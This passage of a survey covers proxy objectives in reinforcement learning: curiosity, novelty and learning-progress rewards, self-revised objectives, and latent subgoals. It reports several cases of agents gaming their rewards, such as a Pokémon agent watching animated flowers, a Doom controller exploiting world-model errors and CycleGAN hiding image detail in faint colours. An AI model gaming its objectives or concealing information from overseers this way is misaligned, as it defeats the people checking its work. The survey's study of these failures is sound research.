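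Neth's remaining reservations apply to most of the theory. His results concern the long run and give no estimate of when things turn bad. They also leave out chance, other people's reactions and changes unrelated to the optimiser. He suggests optimising a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This works only if people notice the decline, which may come late or have some other cause, and if the system lets them switch it off.

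### When the system makes the proxy

In nearly all of this work, people set the proxy once and the system optimises it. Arbital distinguishes what people value ($V$), the formal target they gave the system ($T$), and the system's current estimate of that target ($U$). As the system learns, $U$ gets closer to $T$, and the remaining error is the gap between $T$ and $V$. That gap may be dangerous, but it is fixed, and people can look for it. A system that revises its own objective changes $T$ as well as $U$, so the gap between $T$ and $V$ can change too.

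Revision does not have to make the objective worse. If the system learns from people as it goes, each new version can carry more information about what they want, and Marklund and colleagues name this kind of continual updating as a promising remedy. But if the system revises its objective $\hat r_t$ without any new evidence about people, a basic result of information theory applies:

$$I(r^*; \hat r_{t+1})\ \leq\ I(r^*; \hat r_t)$$

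Revising the objective, however cleverly, can preserve or lose information about the true reward but cannot add any.

Maier and colleagues describe how a system in use also changes the data by which it judges itself. Recommendations, for example, can alter what users like, so a score can rise because the users changed. They argue that nobody can find the breaking point of a proxy in advance, because that would require an exact statement of the true goal, and the proxy is needed only because no such statement is available. They conclude that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation. This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support, since so much depends on the unknown distribution of errors, but the breaking point is hard to locate.

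Most tools for detecting drift assume a fixed reference. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent answers. A fall from a healthy value near 1 towards zero or below is a warning sign. The method needs a separate stream of true rewards, but a system that generates its own objective has only the current and earlier versions of that objective.

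Comparing each version of an objective only with the one before it can hide a large drift. Suppose each revision has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous version, and the changes are independent of one another. A system that checks each version against the last finds 0.95 every time, but the correlation with the original objective falls to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ after 20 revisions and to about 0.08 after 50. Keeping a copy of the first version would expose this drift, but that version was also only a proxy, and some of the changes may have been improvements. To tell whether they were, someone has to compare the current objective with new human judgments that the system had no part in producing.

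## Goals chosen by curiosity, novelty or learning progress

An autotelic agent trains mostly without new human judgments, so what it learns depends heavily on the internal reward it uses to choose goals. Researchers have mainly tried rewarding prediction error, novelty, learning progress and diversity of skills. Each is a proxy for something people want from an exploring robot.

### One round of the loop

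Colas and colleagues describe an autotelic agent's training as a loop. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent simple enough to follow by hand. It stays in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a game in which all observations and actions are text. A goal is a phrase that may appear in the game's description of the room, such as "a substance called sodium chloride". Each round has five steps.

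1. The agent samples a goal from the phrases it has collected so far.
2. It attempts the goal, choosing among roughly 800 possible actions at each moment, until the phrase appears or time runs out.
3. It scores the attempt, with 1 if the phrase appears word for word in the description and 0 if not.
4. It updates its policy from stored attempts. If it tried to make ice and ended up with a cup of water, it stores the attempt as a success at getting a cup of water, so it can learn from failures too.
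5. It updates its choice of goals. New phrases join the list, and the agent can favour goals that it reaches only some of the time.

A program called the social peer supplies the new labels in step 4. It names only goals that lead towards freezing or boiling water. Teodorescu and colleagues found that a peer that named everything filled the agent's memory with detailed goals and kept it from making harder discoveries. So the agent chose its own goals, but people had decided which ones were relevant. The four internal rewards below are meant to work without that help.

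### Prediction error and the noisy television

A curious robot predicts what it will see next and earns a reward for being wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

$$r_t = \| f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's observation at moment $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $\phi$ reduces an observation to a short list of features, and $f$ is the robot's prediction of the next features. The error is meant to measure how much the robot could learn from a step. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which revived interest in this reward, presents it as a way to explore when task rewards are rare and to pick up skills that might be useful later.

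However, a prediction can be wrong because the robot hasn't learned something yet or because nobody could learn it. Imagine a television with 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which is always off by 0.5. The distance between prediction and picture is therefore

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$$

however long the robot watches. Everything else in the house becomes predictable with practice and stops paying, while the television pays the same forever. This is the noisy-television problem.

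Burda and colleagues tested whether a television could distract a curious agent. The agent had to cross a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, perhaps because they also received the task reward, which a purely curious agent would lack. Burda and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in a world that isn't random if the agent's model is too simple or its camera sees too little. A household robot, for example, might get stuck in front of a tumble dryer.

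One attempted remedy is to choose features $\phi$ that contain only what the agent's actions can affect, which excludes a television playing by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails once the agent has the remote control, because the picture then depends on its actions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the effect in a simulation of a car in a valley. An agent using curiosity with such features reached 91% of the car's possible combinations of position and speed, but only 13% after they added an action that replaced its observations with random numbers.

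*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 cells, each showing a 200-pixel pattern. Each cell's pattern stayed fixed in one half of the grid and changed at random on each visit in the other. The table gives the average prediction error after 35,000 steps in the fixed half, where the patterns could be learned.

| What the agent earned reward for | Error in the learnable half |
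|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement in prediction after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent that pursued prediction error learned nothing useful about the learnable half. It spent almost all its time among the random cells. The comparison shows that an internal reward can be worse than none, although random movement is an unusually strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts on the border between the halves.

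Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is to add a second network that learns to predict how much error will remain on each cell after training. The agent is rewarded only for error above that level, so its reward for visiting random cells soon drops to about zero. They have tested this only on the grid, and the agent must still visit random cells often enough for the second network to learn how much error will remain there.

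### Novelty and the Pokémon agent

Novelty rewards need no prediction. The agent keeps a memory $M$ of past observations and earns the distance from its new observation $s_{t+1}$ to the nearest one in memory:

$$r_t = \min_{s' \in M} d(s_{t+1}, s')$$

The distance is a proxy for exploring new places, and it works as long as new places look different from those already visited and visited places still look the same.

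In *Pokémon Red*, the player walks through a large world, catches creatures and defeats a series of rivals. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a significant reward from the game, so it makes sense to add a reward for exploration. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Peter Whidden describes the first exploration reward he tried. His program stored shrunken copies of the screen. If the current screen differed from every stored copy by more than a set threshold, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

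At first this worked well, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. It then stayed in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. These movements kept producing screens that the program had not stored, and each new screen earned as much reward as a step into unknown territory. Twenty things that switch independently between two positions can combine into over a million different screens. Whidden said that "our objective was better satisfied by watching the flowers and waves" than by setting out on a journey.

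He raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy because the cause was visible and the animations were small. But the threshold depends only on the size of a change, so raising it also excludes small changes that matter, and a large enough animation would still count as new.

Dharna and colleagues consider a more thorough fix, which is to give the agent a description of what is on the screen, such as "there are flowers", instead of the pixels. They warn that this may only move the problem to a higher level, where the agent finds new ways to trigger the reward. A household robot that ignored flickering light and recorded only the positions of objects could still earn novelty rewards indefinitely by rearranging forks.

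### Learning progress

A robot can also be rewarded for getting better. Let $C_t(g)$ be its success rate at goal $g$ over recent attempts. Its learning progress is the change since some earlier moment $t-k$:

$$LP_t(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g)|$$

The robot then practises the goals with the highest progress more often. Because this measure uses the absolute value of the change, the robot also returns to skills it is losing. Progress can also be measured for predictions, as the old error minus the new one. Both measures are meant to identify the goals where practice will most improve the robot's long-term ability.

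This helps with the television. Watching static never improves predictions of static, so the expected progress is zero, while a learnable pattern gives reward until the robot has learned it. Hou and colleagues tested a reward of this kind in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions. Their agent visited 1,434 positions when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when it had an action that replaced its view with a random photograph. In both cases it visited more than any other method they compared. The protection has a drawback where nothing is random. Without noise, a novelty method came first in the maze, and four of the six rival methods covered more than theirs in the car simulation, though all six covered less than their method when there was noise.

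The grid experiment seems to contradict this, since the agent that earned reward for improvement did worse than random movement. The results differ because that agent measured progress by comparing its error before and after a single training step, which gives a very noisy estimate. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict the average earlier error, and prove that without such averaging the reward can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

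Noise affects measurements of competence too. Suppose a robot sets itself the goal of tossing heads, and measures its progress as the absolute difference between its success rate over 20 tosses and its rate over the previous 20. It can't improve, but chance alone makes the two rates differ by about 0.13 on average, and the measure counts any difference, even a decline, as progress. With 2,000 tosses in each batch the average difference falls to about 0.013, but the robot needs a hundred times as many tosses.

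Even a perfect measure of progress favours whatever is easy to improve at. Suppose that over a week the robot's success rate at balancing spoons rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its success rate at washing wine glasses without breaking them rises from 0.05 to 0.06. If it divides its time in proportion to progress, it spends about 98% of it on spoons. Some systems multiply progress by the failure rate, to favour goals that the agent has yet to master, but spoons would still get about 94%. Neither formula includes how much the family cares about each skill.

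Once the robot has mastered spoons, it stops making progress on them and moves on. Rewarding learning progress therefore mostly affects the order in which a robot learns skills. In a small world it may eventually learn them all, and practising the easy ones may even help it learn the hard ones faster. But a house offers an enormous number of easy tricks, and if early practice on a difficult skill brings no success at all, the robot can't tell that skill from an impossible one.

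Measuring progress becomes harder as the number of possible goals grows, because the agent can't practise each one to find out how fast it improves. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to predict its own progress, including on goals it has never tried. In a test environment called Little-Zoo, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless experts supplied extensive knowledge about the goals. This makes learning more efficient, but someone still has to decide which goals the agent can choose from.

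### Diverse skills that do very little

Instead of looking for one interesting thing at a time, an agent can try to acquire a whole set of different behaviours. It draws a label $z$ at random, say a number from 1 to 8, and acts according to that label. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states $s$ that the agent reaches and guesses the label. Training rewards the agent when the guess is right. This maximises a lower limit on the mutual information between labels $Z$ and states $S$:

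$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)\ \geq\ H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid s)]$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the states, $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label. Ideally, people can later choose from the resulting skills, or combine them, to do their own tasks.

With eight equally likely labels, an agent can score at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A robot would reach that maximum by doing a different household chore for each label, or by raising its hand to a different height for each label, with the heights a centimetre apart, provided that the discriminator could tell them apart. The hand movements are far easier to learn, and once the robot has learned them, it can't increase its score by attempting anything else.

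*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows this happening with a simulated robot arm and an object on a table. A well-known method based on mutual information learned to move the gripper in various ways and ignored the object. A later method that rewards the distance travelled also ignored it, because moving the gripper a long way is also enough to earn the reward. People can prevent this by restricting the reward to the object's position, but then they have chosen what the skills are about.

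Park and colleagues instead change how the agent measures distance. A change from state $s$ to state $s'$ counts as

$$d(s, s') = -\log p(s' \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the probability of that change under the robot's current skills. Gripper movements happen constantly and soon count for little, while sliding the object is rare and counts for a lot. Once the robot slides the object often, that becomes less valuable too, and the robot looks for something harder. With this measure the arm learned to move the object without any human guidance. This removes the incentive to stop at trivial movements, but rarity is still a proxy for usefulness. Breaking a plate is also a change that the robot's usual movements seldom produce.

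### The humanoid that moved on its hips

In another account that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers searched for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk. They sorted gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. A value of 1 meant that a foot never left the ground, and they assumed no gait could score 0 for both feet, because a walker has to put its feet down.

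Simulations of this kind normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. When the researchers removed that rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Each foot almost never touched the ground.

This was a success by the researchers' own measure, since the search had found a gait that they thought impossible. The gait might even be useful to a robot with damaged feet. Anyone who wanted a humanoid that walks would reject it, but the remaining objective included no term for staying upright. Engineers use the height rule mainly to save computation and make learning more stable, but it had also ruled out every way of moving along the floor, which became obvious only when the rule was removed.

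### What these drives are good for

The best argument for internal rewards is that an agent can't learn from a reward it never finds. In the nine-room maze without a television, Burda and colleagues' agent never reached the goal with only the task reward. With curiosity added, it typically learned to get there every time. Curiosity also improved scores in four of five Atari games where points are rare, with no tuning of the balance between the two rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most internal rewards lead to no points, Hou and colleagues' agent scored within 20 million steps, while a well-known curiosity method took 50 million.

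Curiosity can produce competent play even when the agent never sees a score. Burda and colleagues ran purely curious agents on 48 Atari games, and the better version outscored random play in about three quarters of them. Another agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* In *Breakout*, hitting bricks makes the pattern on the screen more complicated, and losing the last life resets it to one the agent can already predict. The agent therefore learned to stay alive without being rewarded for surviving.

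In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity may have succeeded in other games largely because designers arrange them so that a player who keeps finding something new also makes progress. Kitchens aren't arranged that way, and a robot looking for novelty in one could find plenty in the cutlery drawer without doing anything useful. The results on games therefore probably overstate how well curiosity would match what a family wants.

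### How well the skills transfer

The other argument for these drives is that an agent can explore first and reuse what it has learned when people set a task. The widest recent comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 internal rewards on the same kind of agent. Each agent explored without a task and built a world model from what it saw. The researchers then trained a controller for a set task inside that model and compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task from the start.

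The results depended strongly on the environment. On 25 tasks that involved moving a simulated body, where the agent received the joint positions directly, agents trained on many of the internal rewards did as well as agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw only as images, the best internal reward reached 51% of the task-trained score. Many rewards for covering new states or learning distinguishable skills did no better than random exploration in Craftax, though they had done better on the simulated bodies. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, and simple prediction error did particularly well in Craftax.

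One likely reason for the gap is that the body tasks mostly require moving around, which an agent practices when it explores for almost any reason. In Craftax, many achievements depend on earlier ones, and aimless exploration may rarely complete the chain. Keller and colleagues also suspect that skill-based rewards work poorly with images because they rely on estimates of mutual information that are difficult to make. Their comparison favors the internal rewards in one respect, since the agents lacked only task-directed practice and still received task rewards to train the controller.

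Other 2026 studies find that agents learn later tasks faster if they explore first. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) introduces ROVER and compares it with four earlier internal rewards and with training from scratch. ROVER learned later tasks faster than all of them and reached higher final scores with limited practice. Its exploration phase requires extra training, which makes more sense when the agent goes on to learn many tasks than when it learns one.

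Transferring skills to a new place is harder. According to *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026), skills often fail in a new layout if the agent learned them by covering states according to how many steps apart they are. Those distances are specific to one layout. A robot that organises its skills around the route from the sofa to the fridge has learned little that it can use in a house with different walls. The paper proposes making each skill depend only on the features needed to carry it out, so that opening a door works the same way wherever the door is.

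*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) tested transfer to new goals, rules and maps. The agents moved around small grid worlds where objects react with one another, and 100,000 combinations of goal, rules and objects were held back for testing. During training, one agent searched for difficult goals and a second practised them. The system chose goals of intermediate difficulty, judged by how well the second agent did after several attempts, because a goal that looks impossible at first may be manageable after practice. The second agent explored and adapted better on the held-back tasks than agents that had learned from scratch or from the mutual-information method that ignored the object on the table.

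People still had to define what a goal was. Pappalardo's main version defines a goal as a count of each kind of object in the grid, so the agent practises making and using up objects, regardless of where they are. An alternative version defines a goal as an exact arrangement of the grid together with the agent's position. Pappalardo acknowledges that the choice of definition builds in a view of which behaviours are worth mastering. An agent trained on counts would get no practice at putting a cup on the right shelf, because moving the cup changes no count.

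## Subgoals that exist only in a system's internal representation

A goal such as "two cups in the sink" is easy to read, even when an agent has chosen it for itself. Latent subgoals, which can be vectors of hundreds of numbers, are much harder to read, but they remove the need to list the possible steps of a task in advance. People usually still choose the final task, so the worry is about the steps the system takes to complete it.

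The numbers come from an encoder, a neural network that compresses the camera's view into a vector. One vector describes the household robot's current view of the kitchen, and another of the same length can describe a view the robot should bring about, such as an open dishwasher.

### A manager and a worker

The classic arrangement splits the controller into two networks, a manager and a worker. The manager periodically takes the current state vector and outputs a target vector. The worker chooses motor commands and receives reward for moving the state towards the target. The manager receives reward from the task, so training favours targets that lead the worker to complete it. Loading a dishwasher takes thousands of motor commands but perhaps a few dozen targets, which makes it easier to trace a success back to the decisions that caused it.

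Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this in 1992 as "feudal reinforcement learning". Feudal Networks, a system from 2017, learned both levels directly from pixels, but its worker also received the task reward and could learn the task without much help from the manager. It showed no clear advantage over an ordinary network with one level, according to Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Their own system, Director, gives the worker no task reward in its standard version. At each step the worker earns

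$$r^{\text{worker}}_t = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max(\|g\|, \|s_{t+1}\|)$$

where $g$ is the target and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the worker reaches. The reward is 1 when the two vectors are identical, and lower when they differ in direction or length.

Dividing by $m^2$ prevents the worker from earning the full reward by matching only the target's direction. Suppose the target is $(4, 3)$ and the worker reaches $(0.4, 0.3)$, which has the right direction but a tenth of the length. Ordinary cosine similarity compares only directions, so it would give this state the full reward of 1. Under that reward, a worker could stay close to zero, where a tiny movement is enough to satisfy any target. Director's formula gives the same state a reward of only 0.1.

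The manager maximises the discounted total of

$$r^{\text{manager}}_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + 0.1\, \|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the state vector after another network has compressed it into a short code and reconstructed it. The network reconstructs familiar states well but not unfamiliar ones, so the second term is a novelty bonus. Director rescales the two terms to a comparable size before adding them. The manager also uses the short codes to choose a new target every eight steps. A state vector has 1,024 numbers, but a code has only eight symbols with eight options each, so there are $8^8$, or about 17 million, possible targets.

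Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find a goal in a maze using a first-person camera, with no reward until it touched the goal. Director learned all four mazes, while a comparable agent without the hierarchy learned only the smallest. The novelty bonus was necessary here only for the manager, and giving the worker one too made the robot's leg movements too chaotic.

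### What a decoded subgoal shows

Director's world model can decode a target vector into a picture, so people can look at the subgoals. In *Pong*, the picture showed a higher score at the top of the screen, and the worker reached that score by outplaying its opponent. In a humanoid walking task, the picture showed a body with its arms spread, and the worker made energetic forward jumps. In Crafter, the gathering and crafting game, the pictures showed more wood and stone in the inventory and, at nightfall, a small cave or island to hide in.

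In some of these pictures, the subgoal is a sign of success rather than success itself. A higher number on the *Pong* display is a safe target because the worker can't change the display without winning points. A dishwasher's "finished" light is less safe because the worker could make it glow by running the machine empty. The manager would learn to abandon that target only if the task reward distinguished clean dishes from a finished cycle.

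A picture also leaves out parts of a goal. Spread arms don't explain why the humanoid jumped forward. Hafner and colleagues point out that the vectors can contain velocities, which a still image can't show, and they think the manager's goals in a similar walking task probably included high forward speed as well. For the household robot, "wine glass above the rack" could decode to the same picture whether the glass is at rest or moving at two metres per second.

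Pictures can also show irrelevant details, because the decoder always draws a complete scene. In a game of collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, the worker reached the objects in the target picture regardless of the wall textures. Someone who saw only the picture couldn't have known that the textures didn't matter.

An ordinary-looking image can carry detail that people cannot see. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a system trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again, which learned to hide the details of each photograph in faint variations in the map's colours. In one case it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked plain grey. Nobody has found such hidden content in Director's subgoals. But Director's worker receives the vector, not the picture, so a harmless-looking picture is weak evidence that the subgoal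 is harmless.

### How a prediction becomes the next level's subgoal

Newer systems often drop the trained manager and find subgoals by searching. They rely on a world model that predicts the next state vector from the current one and an action. People supply a picture of the finished task, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to it. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this with two world models, one that predicts in long steps and one that predicts in short steps. Let $z_1$ be the vector for the current view and $z_g$ the vector for the goal picture. The high-level planner solves

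$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H}\ \big\| F_2(z_1;\, l_1,\dots,l_H) - z_g \big\|_1$$

where $F_2$ is the long-step model's final prediction and each $l$ is a macro-action, a short code that stands for a whole stretch of movement. The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute differences. The best plan passes through a series of predicted states, and the first of these, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal for the low-level planner:

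$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_h}\ \big\| F_1(z_1;\, a_1,\dots,a_h) - \tilde z_1 \big\|_1$$

Here $F_1$ is the short-step model and each $a$ is an ordinary motor command. The robot carries out the first commands, looks again and replans.

On a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it elsewhere, this hierarchical planner succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. A single-level planner, which had only the short-step model, never succeeded. A single-level planner tends to head straight for the goal, but to move a cup to the left, the arm must first go down to the cup, which can make the view less like the goal picture. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the two planners did about equally well when the goal was 25 steps away (89% and 84%). At 75 steps, the hierarchical planner succeeded 61% of the time and the single-level planner 17%. The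 hierarchical planner also needed as little as a third of the computation.

Both models in that system use the same kind of vector. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, give each level its own encoder, so that higher levels can describe the world more coarsely. The top level, $L$, plans towards the goal picture in its own code. Each lower level $\ell$ predicts in its own code, translates the prediction into the code of the level above, and minimises

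$$\big\| E^{(\ell+1)}(\hat z^{(\ell)}) - \hat z^{(\ell+1)} \big\|^2$$

where $\hat z^{(\ell)}$ is its own prediction, $E^{(\ell+1)}$ is the translation, and $\hat z^{(\ell+1)}$ is the subgoal from above. The table gives success rates on 50 simulated tasks per environment, averaged over three training runs.

| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
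| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Moving through four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

In the first three environments, each added level up to the third increased success with less planning computation. Performance on the block task probably collapsed because its recordings are short. Higher levels need longer stretches of data, so the four-level version could use only 14% as many training examples as the single-level one.

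Zhang and colleagues also measured what information each level keeps by training small networks to recover facts about the scene from the vectors. In the maze, higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs. In the four rooms, they kept the agent's position but lost that of a second dot, which wandered and sometimes jumped to a random place. This happens because training rewards each encoder for producing predictable vectors, and the dot's movements are not predictable far ahead.

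That makes the higher levels easier to describe in words, but it also means they keep or drop details based on how predictable those details are. The wandering dot was irrelevant to the task, but in a kitchen, the thing whose position is hard to predict ten seconds ahead might be a toddler. The lowest level would still represent the toddler, but it scores its plans using the representation from the level above, which may no longer include the toddler.

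### Subgoals that nothing can reach

A subgoal represented as a vector can describe a situation that can't occur. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the next subgoal from videos of people or programs doing a task, and a separate world model finds the actions to reach it. The paper notes that the simplest version of the network predicts the average of what came next in the demonstrations, which may be unreachable or undesirable if there are several ways to do the task. For example, if half the demonstrations carry a cup to the left of a lamp and half to the right, the average path goes through the lamp.

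The other version samples several possible subgoals and keeps the one the world model predicts will be easiest to reach. This avoids averaging the subgoals but brings back regressional Goodhart, because the world model's errors now affect the choice.

The hierarchical planners reduce the risk by keeping their macro-actions close to those in the training data. For example, Zhang and colleagues cut off the most extreme 2% at each end in their simulated tasks. Director's manager is protected differently, because it loses reward when it gives the worker an impossible target. In practice, it often learns to choose the most distant targets that the worker can still reach.

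### Close in the code but no closer to the goal

All these systems treat a shorter distance between two vectors as progress, so the distance is a proxy. In the maze, distances to the goal in the lowest level's code were nearly the same everywhere except right next to the goal, so they gave a planner further away almost no guidance. Zhang and colleagues measured how steadily the distance to the final goal fell along expert demonstrations, on a scale where 1 means it fell throughout. The lowest level's distance scored between 0.48 and 0.75 in the four simulated environments. Distances to nearby subgoals scored between 0.89 and 1.00, which helps explain why splitting up the task works.

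A more abstract code isn't always a better measure of distance to the goal. The researchers kept the low-level planner the same and changed only the code it used to measure that distance. In the maze and the four rooms, at least one of the higher-level codes raised the success rate at every depth they tried. On the cube task, the third and fourth levels' codes roughly halved the success rate. The researchers don't establish why, but a code that treats two nearly identical arm positions as the same would be a poor guide to grasping. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the real robot arm's failures were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth, which suggests its coarse subgoals had lost detail the low-level planner needed.

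The clearest failure came when Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of videos of real robot arms in many different rooms. Within each video, the room stays the same and is easy to predict, while the arm keeps moving. The encoder learned to represent the room and leave out the arm. In that representation, the arm is about equally close to the goal wherever it is, and the resulting plans scored zero on a scale where zero means leaving the arm still and 100% means copying the expert's path. The remedy was an extra training term that required another network to work out which action came between two successive vectors from the encoder, which forced the encoder to represent the arm. This amounts to people deciding that whatever the robot's actions affect is relevant. That rule is sensible, but it would still leave out relevant events the robot doesn't cause, such as a pot boiling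 over.

### The Doom agent and its imaginary monsters

A planner can also find actions that work only in its world model. A well-known case comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the game *Doom*. They trained a world model on 10,000 recorded games of random play, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. The controller's reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that kept the imaginary monsters from firing during some runs and could make a fireball vanish as it began to form, neither of which is possible in the real game.

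The controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the inner workings of the game engine. They made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that depended on one exact prediction would often fail. The table shows the average survival time for controllers trained at different levels of randomness. A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game.

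| Randomness of the model | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the setting in the first row, the imaginary monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to exploit and nothing to learn. The early experiments are therefore better evidence that optimisation exploits a model's mistakes, although the first row looks more dramatic. In both cases, a near-perfect score inside a learned model can go with worse-than-random play outside it.

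The planners from 2026 are less exposed than the *Doom* agent because they keep checking what actually happens. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the planner carries out ten steps, observes the result and plans again, so the results soon contradict a plan that depends on an impossible event. Replanning doesn't help much if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if the first ten steps do damage that the robot can't undo.

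### Learning what to predict

Some systems learn quantities that start with no set role, whereas a latent subgoal serves as a state for the worker to reach. Most reinforcement-learning methods train an agent to predict the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a machine can work out for itself what an agent should predict.

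Their agents output a policy and a list of 30 numbers, $y$, with no assigned meaning. A second network, with settings $\eta$, sets the training targets for both. An outer loop then adjusts that network to solve

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{environments}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new agents}}\,[\,G\,]$$

where $G$ is the reward that an agent can earn at the end of its training. The 30 numbers can therefore come to mean anything that helps agents learn. The researchers ran the search on simple grid worlds and other toy problems, then used the resulting learning rule to train agents on Atari games. The agents beat human scores in 14 of the games, though the best rules designed by people still did better overall.

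Oh and colleagues then examined what the numbers had come to represent. Some were high near rewards and spread to neighbouring places, as values do. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a conventional value estimate. It could also recover values for agents that discount future rewards more steeply, which it couldn't do from the conventional estimate. The rule brought two different sets of random initial predictions to almost the same result.

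So the search had largely rediscovered, in a richer form, a concept that people already had. This makes the rule less alien than it first appears, but finding values in $y$ doesn't show what else it contains. The rule also seems to have worked well because the search was free to choose what $y$ meant. A version restricted to conventional values was easier to train but did much worse on the toy problems. In 2025 the same group published a much larger search in *Nature*, and the rule it discovered beat all existing ones on the Atari benchmark. People may therefore have to give up some performance if they insist on knowing in advance what every learned quantity means. They can also study the quantities afterwards, as researchers have done with the chess concepts inside AlphaZero.

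### Subgoals in plain words

Another option is to have the manager write subgoals in a language that people already speak. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, built a 3D world in which an agent had to fetch a golden apple from behind a gate that opened only when the agent put an object of the right colour on a sensor. They recorded pairs of people doing similar tasks, with one person typing instructions and the other carrying them out. A low-level agent learned to follow instructions by imitating the person who carried them out, and a high-level agent learned to write them, partly by imitating the person who typed them and partly from the task reward.

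The researchers froze the low-level agent before training the high-level one. If both had kept learning, a command like "pick up the red block" could have come to mean something else. The high-level agent could succeed only with commands that the low-level agent had learned from people, so its output stayed readable. On the harder tasks, the high-level agent used "Drop it" more often, apparently to correct the low-level agent after it had picked up the wrong thing.

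The hierarchical agent learned both the easy and the hard tasks, while an agent with the same data but no hierarchy learned only the easy ones. The high-level agent learned none of the tasks in the time allowed when it was trained with only imitation or only reward. So the method needed recordings of people giving instructions as well as carrying them out, which is a lot of human work for four tasks. A language model could perhaps supply the instructions instead.

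Words are also less flexible than vectors. Ahuja and colleagues describe language as a "lossy channel" that drops visual detail but keeps most of what matters to people. That is enough for "put the cup on the shelf", but an ordinary sentence can't specify the grip that keeps a wet glass from slipping. Readable commands may also be slightly misleading. Reward training favours whichever sentence makes the low-level agent do something useful, even if that agent has misunderstood it. Only the imitation training pulls the high-level agent back towards what a person would have written.

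Masip and colleagues combine the two approaches. People name the whole task in words, and the system predicts the steps as vectors. Their subgoal network can learn from only one to seven demonstrations per task, without a record of the actions, although it does better with more demonstrations. The words serve only as labels for a fixed set of tasks, and the researchers did not test instructions the system had never seen.

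### When unreadable steps matter

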